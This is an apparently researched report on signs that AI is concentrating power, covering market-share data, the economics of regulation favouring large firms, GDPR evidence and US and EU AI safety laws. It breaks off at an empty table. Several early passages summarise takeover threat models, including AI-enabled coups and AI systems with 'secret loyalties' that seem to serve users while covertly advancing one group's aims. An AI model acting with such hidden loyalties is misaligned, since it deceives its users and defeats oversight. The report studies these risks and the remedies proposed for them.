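# Early warning signs that AI is concentrating power: regulation favouring large firms, surveillance AI and resistance to decentralised alternatives

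## What counts as a warning sign of concentrated power

Power becomes more concentrated when fewer actors can get the outcomes they want despite resistance from others. AI safety researchers, antitrust campaigners and open-source developers have argued that artificial intelligence is concentrating power in a handful of technology firms, in governments, or in the two acting together. As evidence, they cite regulation that favours large firms, the spread of surveillance AI (AI that identifies, tracks or profiles people), and resistance to AI that developers share openly or build without central control.

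Each of these signs also has ordinary explanations. Legislatures regulate products they think dangerous, police forces buy new equipment, and companies guard what they spent billions to build. They would do much of this even if power were spreading out, so it is hard to tell how far any one such event should change an observer's mind.

Compute is the hardware and processing that developers use to train and run AI models. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers set during training, and then run or modify the model without asking its developer. The developer of a closed model keeps the parameters and sells access, so it can set the price, monitor how people use the model and cut them off.

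### Power, concentration and entrenchment

This report defines power as an actor's ability to secure outcomes it favours, including over the resistance of others. The definition comes from *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* (Stead and Hobbs, 2026), which adapts it from the sociologist Max Weber. A large market share is therefore only a clue that a firm has power. A firm with 30% of sales whose customers have nowhere else to go can make them accept more than a firm with 80% whose customers could all switch next month.

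Most concentration of power takes familiar forms, such as monopolies and authoritarian governments, which long predate AI. Stead and Hobbs call it "extreme" only when AI enables a single actor or small group to acquire power, they use that power to severely disempower a majority of people, and the disempowerment becomes entrenched, meaning that others can no longer effectively contest or reverse it.

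Acquiring power can start with unequal access to the best software. One laboratory might pull ahead gradually, or suddenly if its AI systems began improving their successors. Someone might also hack or commandeer an existing system. Unequal access to chips and data centres has a similar effect. Stead and Hobbs also allow for cases where everybody has access but one actor still gains most. A developer could sell its systems to anyone and capture nearly all the profit, and a government could combine widely available AI with a security apparatus that nobody else has.

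Disempowerment includes coups, the slow erosion of democratic checks, control over what people see and believe, and economic dependence. If ministries and whole industries relied on one company's AI services, that company could dictate terms to them.

Entrenchment, the least familiar part of the definition, rests on the claim that leaders' power has historically been subject to several checks. Heads of state have needed generals and senior officials who might turn on them, and company leaders have needed boards and executives. Workers could withhold labour, rival states could apply pressure, and rulers eventually died. Stead and Hobbs argue that AI could weaken each of these checks. Loyal AI systems could replace the ruling coalition and much of the workforce, and a leader's values could persist in machines after the leader's death. Hadshar's *Extreme power concentration*, written for the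 careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, similarly argues that protest loses its force if the economy and the army no longer need people.

The world today is a long way from that. According to Hadshar, no country earns more than a quarter of world GDP, no company earns as much as 1%, and over two billion people live in electoral democracies, although almost six billion live in countries without free and fair elections. Even after a successful AI-enabled coup in one powerful state, the world might still be far from one in which a few people make all the important decisions. Hadshar also lists ways the process could stall. AI may not speed up AI research much, which would let laggards catch up. Commercial competition may keep giving ordinary people access to better models, and existing institutions may adapt in time.

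An observer therefore has to distinguish at least two hypotheses, that power is concentrating somewhat and that it is heading for the extreme case. An event can be good evidence for the first but almost no evidence for the second.

### Firms, governments and alliances

Power concentrates differently in firms and states. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) describes a feedback loop in firms: more data makes a better model, a better model attracts more users, and those users supply more data. Training costs add to the concentration because few companies can afford to build the frontier models that others depend on. In states, according to the paper, power concentrates through surveillance and through automated administration, in which software takes over decisions that officials used to make with some discretion.

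Alliances between governments and companies are harder to classify, and Hadshar describes one in a fictional scenario. The US government, afraid of losing a race with China, merges the country's AI development into a classified council of officials and laboratory executives. The leading company gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security systems and AI advisers. Within a few years, its executives steer most decisions without having seized power. The scenario isn't evidence of how likely this is, but it shows why someone counting government seats or company shares could miss the change.

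Who gains power matters as much as how much they gain. Hadshar points out that stronger government oversight of AI companies could make a corporate power grab harder and a grab by officials easier. Someone worried about the state may therefore see a warning sign in a law that someone worried about firms sees as a safeguard. The 2026 dispute between the AI developer Anthropic and the US Department of War, which Stead and Hobbs call a warning shot, was a conflict between these two kinds of actor.

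### What makes an observation an early sign

An early warning sign has to appear before power is entrenched, while people can still act on it. Rules that favour established firms and restrictions on open models affect who can acquire AI capabilities, so they could appear early. Surveillance affects whether people can organise and resist, and once it covers a whole population, it may be part of the entrenchment rather than a warning of it.

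The observation also has to be more probable if power is concentrating than if it is not. The likelihood ratio expresses this: it is how many times more probable an observation is if a hypothesis is true than if it is false. Bayes' rule then gives the size of the update:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Suppose an observer thinks there is a 20% chance (odds of 1 to 4) that power is concentrating in some country's AI industry. If they then see an event that is three times as probable with concentration as without it, the odds become 3 to 4, or about 43%. If the ratio is only 1.2, the probability rises to 23%, and if it is 1, the probability stays at 20%, however alarming the event looks. These numbers are invented, and in practice the observer has to estimate the ratio by judgement. Composite scores such as the proposed AI Power Disparity Index estimate how unequally actors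 hold power over AI, not how likely it is that power is concentrating.

The second term, the chance of seeing the event even if power is not concentrating, is usually the harder one to estimate. Large companies might support a new AI law because they wrote it to keep rivals out, or because it is reasonable and cheap to obey. Details such as whom the law exempts and what the companies tried to remove from it can distinguish the two cases.

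Finally, other people must be able to check the observation. Anyone can read a statute, and journalists can often obtain a surveillance contract, but outsiders cannot easily check a chief executive's intentions. They might also find it very hard to detect what Hadshar calls secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve its users while covertly advancing the aims of one person or group. Because some of the most feared routes to power would leave little public trace, an absence of visible signs is only weak reassurance.

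### Who proposes the three signs

Critics of AI regulation make both a respectable argument about its effects and a conspiratorial one about its purpose. TRENDS Research, a think tank in Abu Dhabi, argues that burdensome rules such as the European Union's AI Act risk favouring large incumbents, which can absorb compliance costs that may keep new entrants out. This could happen without any bad intent. An opinion piece in The Blaze, a conservative American outlet, describes AI regulation as a means of securing a Big Tech monopoly and decentralised AI as the threat to that monopoly. It argues that useful models can be small, citing the image generator Stable Diffusion, which at 2.5 to 4.5 gigabytes is small enough for an ordinary download. That is relevant to whether small rivals are feasible, but not to why legislators vote as they do.

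In August 2026, Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, also said he feared that a few companies or people would end up controlling AI. He thought alarm about AI's dangers could bring this about by persuading people to trade liberty for safety. Wheatley (2026), in *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, interpreted the remarks as a criticism of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who favours more government regulation. OpenAI is one of these few companies. It has released two open-weight models but keeps its most powerful ones closed.

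Researchers who study power grabs have made the fullest case for concern about surveillance. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set it out in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published by the research group Forethought. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs*, which draws largely on their work, describes three routes: AI developers seize control themselves, someone turns automated military systems against the government, or a political leader uses AI to undermine every possible challenger. Surveillance is part of the third route, where it is used to subdue the opposition.

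The same argument underlies all three signs. Large undertakings have always needed many people, who can refuse to take part. Hadshar's examples are the Manhattan Project, which employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon, which needs 1.5 million to run. If AI does the work, there is no need to persuade those people. This applies to watching a population, which used to require a great many willing staff.

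The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of the technology industry, treats surveillance as a source of corporate advantage as well as a tool of the state. Its report *Artificial Power* argues that AI systems strengthen whoever deploys them and leave people less able to contest decisions made about them, with immigration enforcement as its starkest example. Elsewhere the institute traces the AI boom to the "surveillance business model", in which a few firms built dominant infrastructure on personal data.

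Open-source advocates complain of resistance to open AI. Clément Delangue, chief executive of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face, has told US legislators that open science and open-source AI spread the economic gains by letting small companies build on shared work. Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, warned in 2023 that campaigns to regulate AI out of fear would leave a small number of companies in control of it. Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta also support open models but, according to Wheatley, for a different reason: they argue that American developers should release open-weight models to avoid losing market share to Chinese competitors, almost all of whom already release them. Anthropic declined in July 2026 to endorse open-weight models and has released none. Its refusal is equally consistent with protecting its position and with believing its own warnings about misuse.

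### Disagreement about remedies

These groups share a fear but would respond to it in quite different ways. The AI Now Institute wants governments to use their powers against the largest firms. Its 2023 proposals, as summarised in Fox News' *Big Tech companies have become ‘way too powerful’*, included stronger antitrust enforcement and limits on how much data companies may collect. In a later report, the institute praises the US government's cases against Google and Meta and rejects the pursuit of ever larger AI models altogether, so distributing those models more widely would hardly satisfy it.

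80,000 Hours accepts that very powerful systems may arrive and focuses on who can command them. It proposes monitoring how AI companies use their own models internally, inspecting systems for secret loyalties and publishing the rules that models are meant to follow. It also favours sharing capabilities broadly, but warns that this carries its own risks. Hadshar recommends sharing the best capabilities widely when that is safe, and otherwise with several trusted parties, such as Congress and outside auditors.

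Open-source advocates would go further. The conflict is sharpest over models that will follow any instruction. 80,000 Hours wants companies to restrict access to these models, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, nobody can enforce that restriction on people who have downloaded them.

People who disagree about remedies also disagree about what counts as a warning sign. LeCun treats a push for AI regulation as a sign that a few companies are taking control. The AI Now Institute worries about the opposite trend, in which the US government has moved from holding the industry to account to enabling it, and a "regulatory chill" is spreading in the European Union. Both could be right about particular laws. But an event and its absence cannot both be evidence for the same conclusion, so if regulation in general were a sign of concentration, a lack of regulation would have to be evidence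 against it. A government's decision to regulate AI, or to stop, is therefore very weak evidence until one knows which rule is involved and whom it binds.

### Market concentration in 2026

Concentration is a change over time, so an observer needs a baseline from a known date to detect it. The clearest figures are for the markets that supply AI, and they vary considerably between markets.

Stead and Hobbs put Nvidia's share of AI chip sales at 83% by value in the first quarter of 2026. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia’s rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026) puts its share of computing power at only about three-fifths, with competitors including AMD, Google, Amazon and Huawei. Both figures could be right if Nvidia charges more per unit of computing power than its rivals do, which would itself suggest some market power.

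Nvidia designs chips and pays others to make them. The Taiwanese company TSMC held a record 72.5% of the world contract chipmaking market in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from the research firm TrendForce reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Its nearest rivals, Samsung and China's SMIC, had 5.9% and 5.4%, according to Evertiq's *SMIC narrows gap with Samsung as global foundry revenue hits record* (2026). Stead and Hobbs put TSMC's share of the most advanced chips at about 90%.

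Cloud computing, the renting out of computers over the internet, is less lopsided. Haranas (2026), in *Cloud Market Share Q3*, gives these shares of worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure, from data by Synergy Research Group:

| Company | Q3 2025 | Q3 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 29% | 26% |
| Microsoft | 20% | 19% |
| Google | 13% | 16% |
| Oracle | 3% | 4% |
| Alibaba | 4% | 4% |

The three leaders together held 61% in the third quarter of 2026. Synergy Research Group's *Cloud Market Share Trends* (2025) shows their combined share rising from 61% in 2023 to 62% in 2024 and 63% in 2025, so the latest figure is back at the 2023 level. Differences of a point or two could come from rounding. SpaceX, with 3%, and Anthropic, with 2%, entered Synergy's top ten for the first time. The market had grown by 55% in a year to $168 billion a quarter.

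Economists often summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of their squares, which reaches 10,000 for a pure monopoly. The five cloud companies in the table contribute 1,435 points in 2025 and 1,325 in 2026, and the smaller firms add little. Nvidia's 83% share alone contributes 6,889 points, and TSMC's 72.5% contributes 5,256. The 2023 US merger guidelines classify markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Chips and chipmaking are far above that threshold and cloud services are below it, though a regulator would define each market more narrowly than a worldwide total.

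Much general cloud spending has nothing to do with AI, and a narrower measure, ownership of AI compute, moves in the opposite direction. Epoch AI, a research institute, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. It counts chips in units of Nvidia's H100 processor, based on peak speed, so a Google chip 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 units. The data do not capture every owner, and peak speed is an imperfect guide to useful work, but the rise of eight points in under two years is the clearest sign of a shift among these market figures.

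Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* distinguishes between owning compute and using it. OpenAI and Anthropic rented the vast majority of their compute from cloud companies, and the estimates attribute it to those companies. A separate analysis published by Epoch AI in May 2026 estimated that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute at the end of 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta together probably used less than half. That share may grow much larger within a few years, but the ownership figures would not show the increase if the laboratories kept renting.

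## How regulation can favour large firms

Market shares show how concentrated an industry is, but not why. Regulation is one possible cause. A rule that applies equally to every firm can still help the largest ones, because complying with it may cost them less relative to their size.

### Fixed costs

Suppose a law requires every AI company to document its systems and pay an outside auditor, and complying costs the same amount, F, whatever the company's size. A company that sells q units then pays F/q per unit, so doubling its sales halves its compliance cost per unit.

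If a regulatory duty costs every firm $2 million a year, it takes 0.02% of revenue from a firm with revenue of $10 billion and 10% from a firm with revenue of $20 million. If both firms' profits were previously a tenth of revenue, the duty takes 0.2% of the large firm's profit and all of the small firm's. The small firm can't easily recover the money by raising prices, because its large rival has almost no extra cost to pass on.

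Few real rules fit this model exactly. The cost of some duties, such as handling complaints, grows with the business, so the cost per unit is closer to F/q + v, where v is the part that doesn't shrink with scale. If most of a rule's cost is v, large and small firms face similar costs per unit. A company with dozens of products may also face a larger F than a start-up with one, and small firms can sometimes buy compliance from a specialist for less than doing the work themselves. Any claim that a law favours large firms therefore needs some estimate of how much of the law's cost is fixed.

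### Raising rivals' costs

In the example above, the large firm still loses money, though much less than its rival. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) showed how the large firm could gain instead. The paper's model has one dominant firm, which sets the price, and a fringe of small competitors. Each small firm increases its output until its marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals that price.

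Now suppose a rule raises everyone's costs. The small firms cut their output, which lets the dominant firm sell as much as before at a higher price. It gains if the price rises by more than its own average cost. In this model, the price rise at its original output is:

Δp = ΔMC / (1 + ε / ((1 − σ) × εₛ))

Here ΔMC is the increase in the small firms' marginal cost and σ is the dominant firm's market share. The elasticity of demand, ε, measures how strongly customers cut their purchases when the price rises, and εₛ measures how strongly the small firms expand their output when it does.

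Suppose, with invented numbers, that the dominant firm has 60% of the market, ε = 0.5 and εₛ = 1. A rule that adds $9 to the small firms' marginal cost then raises the price by $4. At its old output, the dominant firm makes $3 more per unit if the rule adds $1 to its average cost, but $1 less if the rule adds $5. If customers can't do without the product, the price rises by nearly the full $9, but if they would all leave at the slightest increase, the price doesn't rise and the dominant firm gains nothing to offset its extra cost.

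A company may therefore sincerely complain that a rule is expensive and still profit from it. Salop and Scheffman thought raising rivals' costs was a more credible strategy than predatory pricing, in which a firm sells at a loss to drive out competitors and hopes to recover the money later. Higher costs for rivals benefit the firm immediately, even if the rivals survive, and are often hard to reverse. Their examples included product standards and other government regulations, and they noted that a mandatory standard might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm. Another example, from the economist Oliver Williamson, was an industry-wide wage agreement that cost small, labour-intensive firms more than large firms that relied on machinery.

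The formula doesn't cover the $2 million duty, because a fixed cost leaves marginal cost unchanged. *Raising rivals fixed costs* (Hviid and Olczak) notes that the traditional literature dealt mainly with variable costs. A fixed duty can still help a dominant firm if it makes some small firms close and deters others from starting. That is a real danger for a start-up with $20 million in revenue and thin margins, but much less of a danger for a start-up with little revenue and a billion dollars from investors. Several of the largest AI developers were once in the second position.

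Regulation that favours large firms does not necessarily harm the public. Higher costs usually mean higher prices, but Salop and Scheffman allowed for cases in which the change that raises costs also makes the product more attractive, so that customers gain despite paying more. A safety standard for AI could both protect the leading firm and improve its product.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

Companies rarely campaign for a law by saying it will hurt their competitors. They need a more acceptable public reason, and often another group already offers one. The economist Bruce Yandle described this in *Bootleggers and Baptists* in 1983, when he was executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission. As a government economist in the 1970s, he had been surprised to find that some businesses feared his efforts to remove costly rules would succeed.

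Yandle's example was the laws that closed American bars and liquor stores on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws because they thought drinking was wrong, and bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, supported them because the laws closed legal sellers for a day. He added that regulators were content too, since a uniform rule is easy to administer and appears fair. A uniform rule is also the most likely to impose a high fixed cost. Yandle gave a much older example as well, in which London's weavers obtained a clause in the Magna Carta requiring all cloth in England to match the London dimensions.

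In AI, the Baptists could be people worried about catastrophic accidents, and the bootleggers could be the leading developers. But the theory doesn't establish whether the Baptists are right, since drinking on Sundays may do harm whatever the bootleggers earn from a ban. *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another economist with experience in government, extends the theory to deregulation, where the moral arguments differ but the coalitions are similar. Yandle himself called his theory "crude" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*.

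Most laws, good and bad, make money for somebody, so the fact that a company would profit from an AI law is weak evidence that the law serves no other purpose. The evidence would be stronger if the company fought for a provision that burdened its rivals and did nothing for safety.

Dickinson (2026) argues in *Law Proofing the Future* that laws written for a particular technology are especially likely to favour large firms. A few such firms stand to gain a great deal from the wording, while the burden is spread thinly across a public with little reason to follow the details. Early rules may also lock in early designs. Dickinson prefers general law, such as contract and fraud law, which applies to everyone and which no industry wrote for itself. But much of general law takes effect after harm has occurred, so it would deal better with a defamatory chatbot than with an accident so large that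 no company could compensate the victims.

### Evidence from the GDPR

The best-studied test of these ideas in the technology industry is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law. The EU passed it in 2016, and it took effect on 25 May 2018. It applies to companies anywhere that serve EU residents and handle their personal data.

*Privacy & market concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2022) examines the vendors that provide websites with advertising, visitor statistics and other services. Vendors often receive data about a website's visitors, so each one is a possible legal risk. The researchers used software to open the home pages of more than 27,000 popular websites, as if browsing from France, and record which vendors each page contacted. They did this once just before the deadline and 13 times afterwards, up to December 2018.

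Within a week of the deadline, the average website had cut its vendors by about 15%, from 14.5 to 12.4, and was more likely to keep the large ones. The table gives the Herfindahl-Hirschman index for all vendors and for the four largest categories, calculated from each vendor's share of links between websites and vendors.

| Vendors | Before the GDPR | One week after | End of 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
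| All | 146 | 171 | 146 |
| Advertising | 348 | 436 | 367 |
| Hosting | 1,892 | 1,936 | 1,862 |
| Audience measurement | 4,116 | 4,355 | 4,093 |
| Social media | 4,251 | 4,412 | 4,103 |

Google and Facebook account for all of the initial 17% rise. Without them, the index for all vendors would have fallen slightly. Websites that had used both Google's advertising platform and a competitor's, and then dropped one, kept Google's 98.9% of the time. Google and Facebook also lost customers, with Facebook falling from 49.8% of the websites to 45.0%, but smaller vendors lost proportionately more.

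Privacy law seems to have helped large firms because websites chose them as vendors. Economists had expected them to gain because users would more readily give consent to a company they recognised, but concentration rose about as much on websites without a consent tool as on websites with one. Websites perhaps thought the large vendors were better or legally safer. If so, a small vendor could lose business even if its own compliance cost it nothing, an effect the fixed-cost model leaves out.

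By the end of the year most of the effect had disappeared, though advertising on the same websites was still 6.3% more concentrated than before. Johnson and colleagues are cautious about the later figures because they had no group of unaffected websites for comparison and the use of vendors had already been growing for years. Weak enforcement may also explain part of the reversal, since regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020. The study shows that a law can shift business towards the largest firms within days, but that the shift may not last. It didn't measure prices or the value of better privacy, so it doesn't show whether people were better or worse off.

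*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janßen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) found a larger and longer-lasting effect on a different market. The study followed 4.1 million apps in Google's Play Store from 2016 to 2019. About 100,000 apps had been disappearing each quarter, but 600,000 disappeared in the quarter the GDPR took effect, and by the end of 2018 the number available had fallen by about a third. The number of new apps fell by 47%. In a survey of 650 German developers, one in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs.

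The apps that disappeared accounted for only about 3% of usage, so few people would have missed them. The apps that developers never launched may matter more. The number of new apps that reached 100,000 installations fell by 40%, nearly as much as the number of new apps overall, which suggests that developers couldn't predict well which ones would succeed. If developers can't predict success at all, a rule that prevents half of new products from launching also prevents half of the future successes.

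A reply from the University of Oxford (2022) disputes that the GDPR caused the exits. Google announced in December 2017 that it would require apps to meet newer technical standards, and then carried out its app store's first large clear-out of old and low-quality apps. The number of apps began to fall about two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple's store, whose developers faced the same law, lost only about a tenth of its apps over the following quarters, similar to its earlier decline. This evidence is a strong objection to blaming the GDPR for all of the exits.

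Google's clear-out is a weaker objection to the finding about new apps because, according to Janßen and colleagues, the number of new apps also roughly halved in Apple's store. However, the decline started before the law took effect in May 2018. Developers may have been anticipating the law, or the app business may have been maturing. The data can't fully separate these explanations because there is no unaffected region to compare.

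Janßen and colleagues also estimated the long-run loss of consumer surplus, which is the value people get from apps beyond what they pay. The loss is 32% if developers cannot predict at all which apps will succeed, and 17.5% if they can predict it slightly, as the figures for successful apps imply. The researchers put the larger loss at $28.74 per user each year and, using other researchers' valuations, the benefit of less intrusive apps at between $1.13 and $11.25. By the same calculation, the smaller loss would be about $16, which is not far above the top of that range. They have little confidence in the dollar figures. The study does not establish whether large developers gained at the expense of small ones, because the number of apps can fall without concentration rising.

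*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance* (Chen, Frey and Presidente, 2022) estimated that companies exposed to the GDPR lost about 8% of their profits, with a larger loss among small technology companies and no significant effect on the biggest ones. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer and colleagues, 2024) used a better comparison group, American firms with the same cloud provider. It found that two years after the law took effect, European firms stored 26% less data than they otherwise would have. Together, the studies make it likely that the GDPR put small firms at some disadvantage, but the size and duration of that disadvantage are much less certain.

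### What the EU AI Act might cost

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest ordinary duties on "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. The European Commission expected 5% to 15% of all AI applications to fall into this category. Its 2021 impact assessment estimated that compliance would cost €6,000 to €7,000 for a typical high-risk system worth €170,000, plus €3,000 to €7,500 for checking that the system conforms. Together, these costs amount to 5% to 9% of the system's value.

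The dispute is mainly about the quality management system that providers of high-risk systems need, which is a set of documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring their products. A study for the Commission estimated that setting one up from scratch costs €193,000 to €330,000, and maintaining it costs about €71,000 a year. These costs are almost entirely fixed. At the upper estimate, setting up the system would cost a company with €2 million in annual revenue 16.5% of that revenue, compared with about 0.003% for a company with €10 billion.

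In 2021 the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank generally sceptical of technology regulation, estimated that a business with €10 million in revenue might pay up to €400,000 to deploy one high-risk AI system, losing 40% of its profit. The estimate included the cost of setting up a quality management system. Researchers at the Centre for European Policy Studies, who had worked on the European Commission study that the numbers came from, said the estimate used them misleadingly. Many companies already have a quality management system, and only a company that had none and did not already meet any of the requirements would pay the full amount.

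Both sides could be right about different firms. A medical device maker already has most of the procedures it needs, while a five-person start-up selling recruitment software probably has none. The Commission's average is a poor guide to the start-up's costs, and the think tank's figure represents most businesses poorly. All of these estimates are also forecasts based on the draft law, which changed considerably before the EU adopted it in 2024. They show that the burden on some small firms could be serious, but not how many would leave the market.

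### Exemptions and penalties

Legislators can reverse the effect of a fixed cost by exempting small firms. If the $2 million duty applies only to firms with more than $100 million in revenue, the firm earning $20 million pays nothing and the firm earning $10 billion still pays 0.02% of its revenue. The rule then slightly favours the smaller firm. Some AI safety laws use such thresholds, based on revenue or compute. The EU's Digital Markets Act goes further, placing its duties only on a few very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers.

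Revenue thresholds can also discourage growth. A company with $99 million in revenue and a 10% margin makes $9.9 million in profit. Once it crosses the threshold, compliance costs it $2 million, and it needs $119 million in revenue to make the same profit as before. Some firms might therefore stay small, or sell themselves to a large company that has already paid for compliance. Phasing in the duty would make the rise in costs more gradual.

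An exemption may also fail to protect the firms it covers. The websites in the GDPR study chose to drop small vendors, and a hospital or bank buying AI software may likewise insist that an exempt supplier follow the full rules.

Penalties can favour large firms in the same way as compliance costs. The GDPR's maximum fine is 4% of global revenue or €20 million, whichever is larger. The maximum is therefore 4% of revenue for a company with €10 billion in revenue, but 100% for one with €20 million. The AI Act reverses this rule for small and medium-sized firms, capping their fines at the smaller of a percentage of revenue and a fixed amount. For the most serious breaches, these are 7% and €35 million, so the company with €20 million in revenue would risk €1.4 million.

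### When weak regulation helps incumbents

A lack of rules can also favour large firms, because it leaves their existing advantages in place. The AI Now Institute argues that this is happening in AI. The cloud companies that rent compute to AI developers have used that position to get a share of the developers' success. In 2025, the institute described an arrangement that entitled Microsoft to 20% of OpenAI's revenue. New cloud companies can also depend on large firms. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, relied heavily on business from Microsoft, a company it was trying to compete with.

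Control over distribution may matter even more if good models become cheap. Google has built its Gemini model into its search engine, which millions of people already use. A US court ruled in 2024 that the company had an illegal monopoly in search. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap and capable model in January 2025, Nvidia's shares fell by nearly 17% in a day, but those of Amazon, Meta and Apple rose. The institute takes this as a sign that cheaper models benefit whoever controls distribution. The price changes are consistent with that view, but one day of trading is weak evidence for it.

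The institute also argues that the cloud companies win if compute stays scarce, because they control the supply, and win if models become efficient, because their costs fall and demand grows. This argument is hard to test because the same companies win in both cases. However, the three largest cloud companies lost a little market share between 2025 and 2026, which would be unexpected if the argument were right.

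Still, the fixed-cost model does leave out rules that restrain large firms. Repealing a paperwork requirement would probably help new entrants, whereas abandoning a rule that stopped Google from favouring its own products would help Google. Even the GDPR study includes an example of what large firms can do when unconstrained. In 2018 neither Google nor Facebook joined the advertising industry's common system for passing on users' consent choices. Websites had to send each of them a separate signal, at extra cost, but overwhelmingly kept using them.

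## Whether AI safety laws protect the leading developers

AI safety laws are a more direct test of these ideas, because critics accuse one developer, Anthropic, of promoting such laws to hold back its competitors. Anthropic's motives are hard to observe, but the text of the laws and the names of the companies that supported them are public.

### The accusation

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known version of this accusation in October 2025. Pietsch (2025), in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*, quotes him as saying that Anthropic had a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy". Regulatory capture means steering regulation to serve the regulated industry's interest instead of the public's. Sacks also held Anthropic mainly responsible for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups. The Decoder's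 *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"* reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration on many subjects.

The argument resumed in August 2026. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'* (Kahn, 2026) describes an alleged strategy to frighten the government into passing strict rules that only Anthropic can easily follow, which would eliminate start-ups and open-source models as competitors. Amodei replied that Anthropic tries to design proposals that slow down frontier developers, including itself, and help smaller ones. He pointed out that many of the rules it has favoured exempt companies with low revenue or training spending.

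A month later Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data analysis company Palantir, said that people close to Anthropic and at OpenAI were paying outside groups to campaign for regulation. He thought this could let an "oligopoly" write the industry's rules and entrench its market power, according to *Anthropic investor Lonsdale says AI firms stoking fear to sway policy* (Brock, 2026). Lonsdale owns a small stake in Anthropic, so he would profit if he were right. He also runs a venture capital firm, and venture capitalists generally want few obstacles for the start-ups they fund.

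If these critics are right about the effect of such laws, the laws should cost smaller developers more, relative to their size, than they cost the leaders.

### What the laws require

California's SB 1047 was the strictest of the American proposals. It would have applied to models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have needed cybersecurity protections and a way to shut the model down completely. It would also have had to hire an outside auditor, assess the model's dangers before release, and withhold any model that posed an unreasonable risk. A new state board would have overseen these rules. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

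Its successor, SB 53, became law in September 2025 and mainly requires developers to publish information. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations but divides the developers above it into two groups. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliated companies, must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or doing over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. These developers must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new frontier model and send the state regular summaries about models they use internally.

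A developer below $500 million has far fewer duties. Its report on a new model need only give basic facts such as the release date, the languages the model supports, its intended uses and a way to contact the company. The developer must also report serious safety incidents, protect whistleblowers and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. Only large developers face the law's civil penalties for breaking the publication and reporting rules.

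New York's RAISE Act now closely resembles California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 and signed amendments in March 2026. The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, compared with 15 days under SB 53.

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models of all sizes. Every provider must document its model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exceptions for open-source models. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses "systemic risk". Providers of models in this category must also evaluate them, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

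| Law | Where the heaviest duties begin | Main duties | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training costs | Safety protocols, shutdown capability, outside audits | 10% of the cost of the training compute, then 30% |
| SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Published safety framework, risk summaries, incident reports | $1 million per violation |
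| RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | As in SB 53, plus registration and a fee | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the European Commission | Model evaluations, risk reduction, incident reports, security | 3% of global revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Little in the two American laws that are in force, or soon will be, supports the claim that they shelter Anthropic from start-ups. A start-up that has never trained a model with 10²⁶ operations has no obligations under either law. Nor does a company that only builds products on other developers' models, according to *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), the law firm DWT's guide to the New York amendments. SB 53's sponsors said the companies above the threshold were spending hundreds of millions of dollars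 or more on training.

Compliance still costs the largest companies least relative to their revenue. If the full duties cost $2 million a year, a company just above the $500 million threshold would spend 0.4% of its revenue on them. Anthropic, which was earning at an annual rate of $65 billion in August 2026, according to Kahn, would spend about 0.003%. But even 0.4% is unlikely to drive a company out of a market where one training run costs a hundred times as much as a year of compliance.

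The European rules are more likely to burden newcomers. Their compute threshold is ten times lower, and they don't exempt companies with low revenue from the heavier duties. The Commission can also consider a model's popularity, including whether it has at least 10,000 registered business users, so a small company with a successful product could face those duties sooner. The fines are also regressive. The €15 million figure exceeds 3% of revenue for any company earning less than €500 million, and is 15% of revenue for one earning €100 million. In the version of the Act adopted in 2024, the lower cap on fines for small firms does not apply to the rules for general-purpose models.

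### Which companies supported them

If safety laws protect the leading developers, those developers should generally want them. The table combines official bill analyses with the companies' public statements. For the EU, it shows which companies signed the 2025 code of practice, a voluntary way to comply with the rules for general-purpose models. A company could sign the code and still dislike the law.

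| Law | Supported | Opposed or asked for changes |
|---|---|---|
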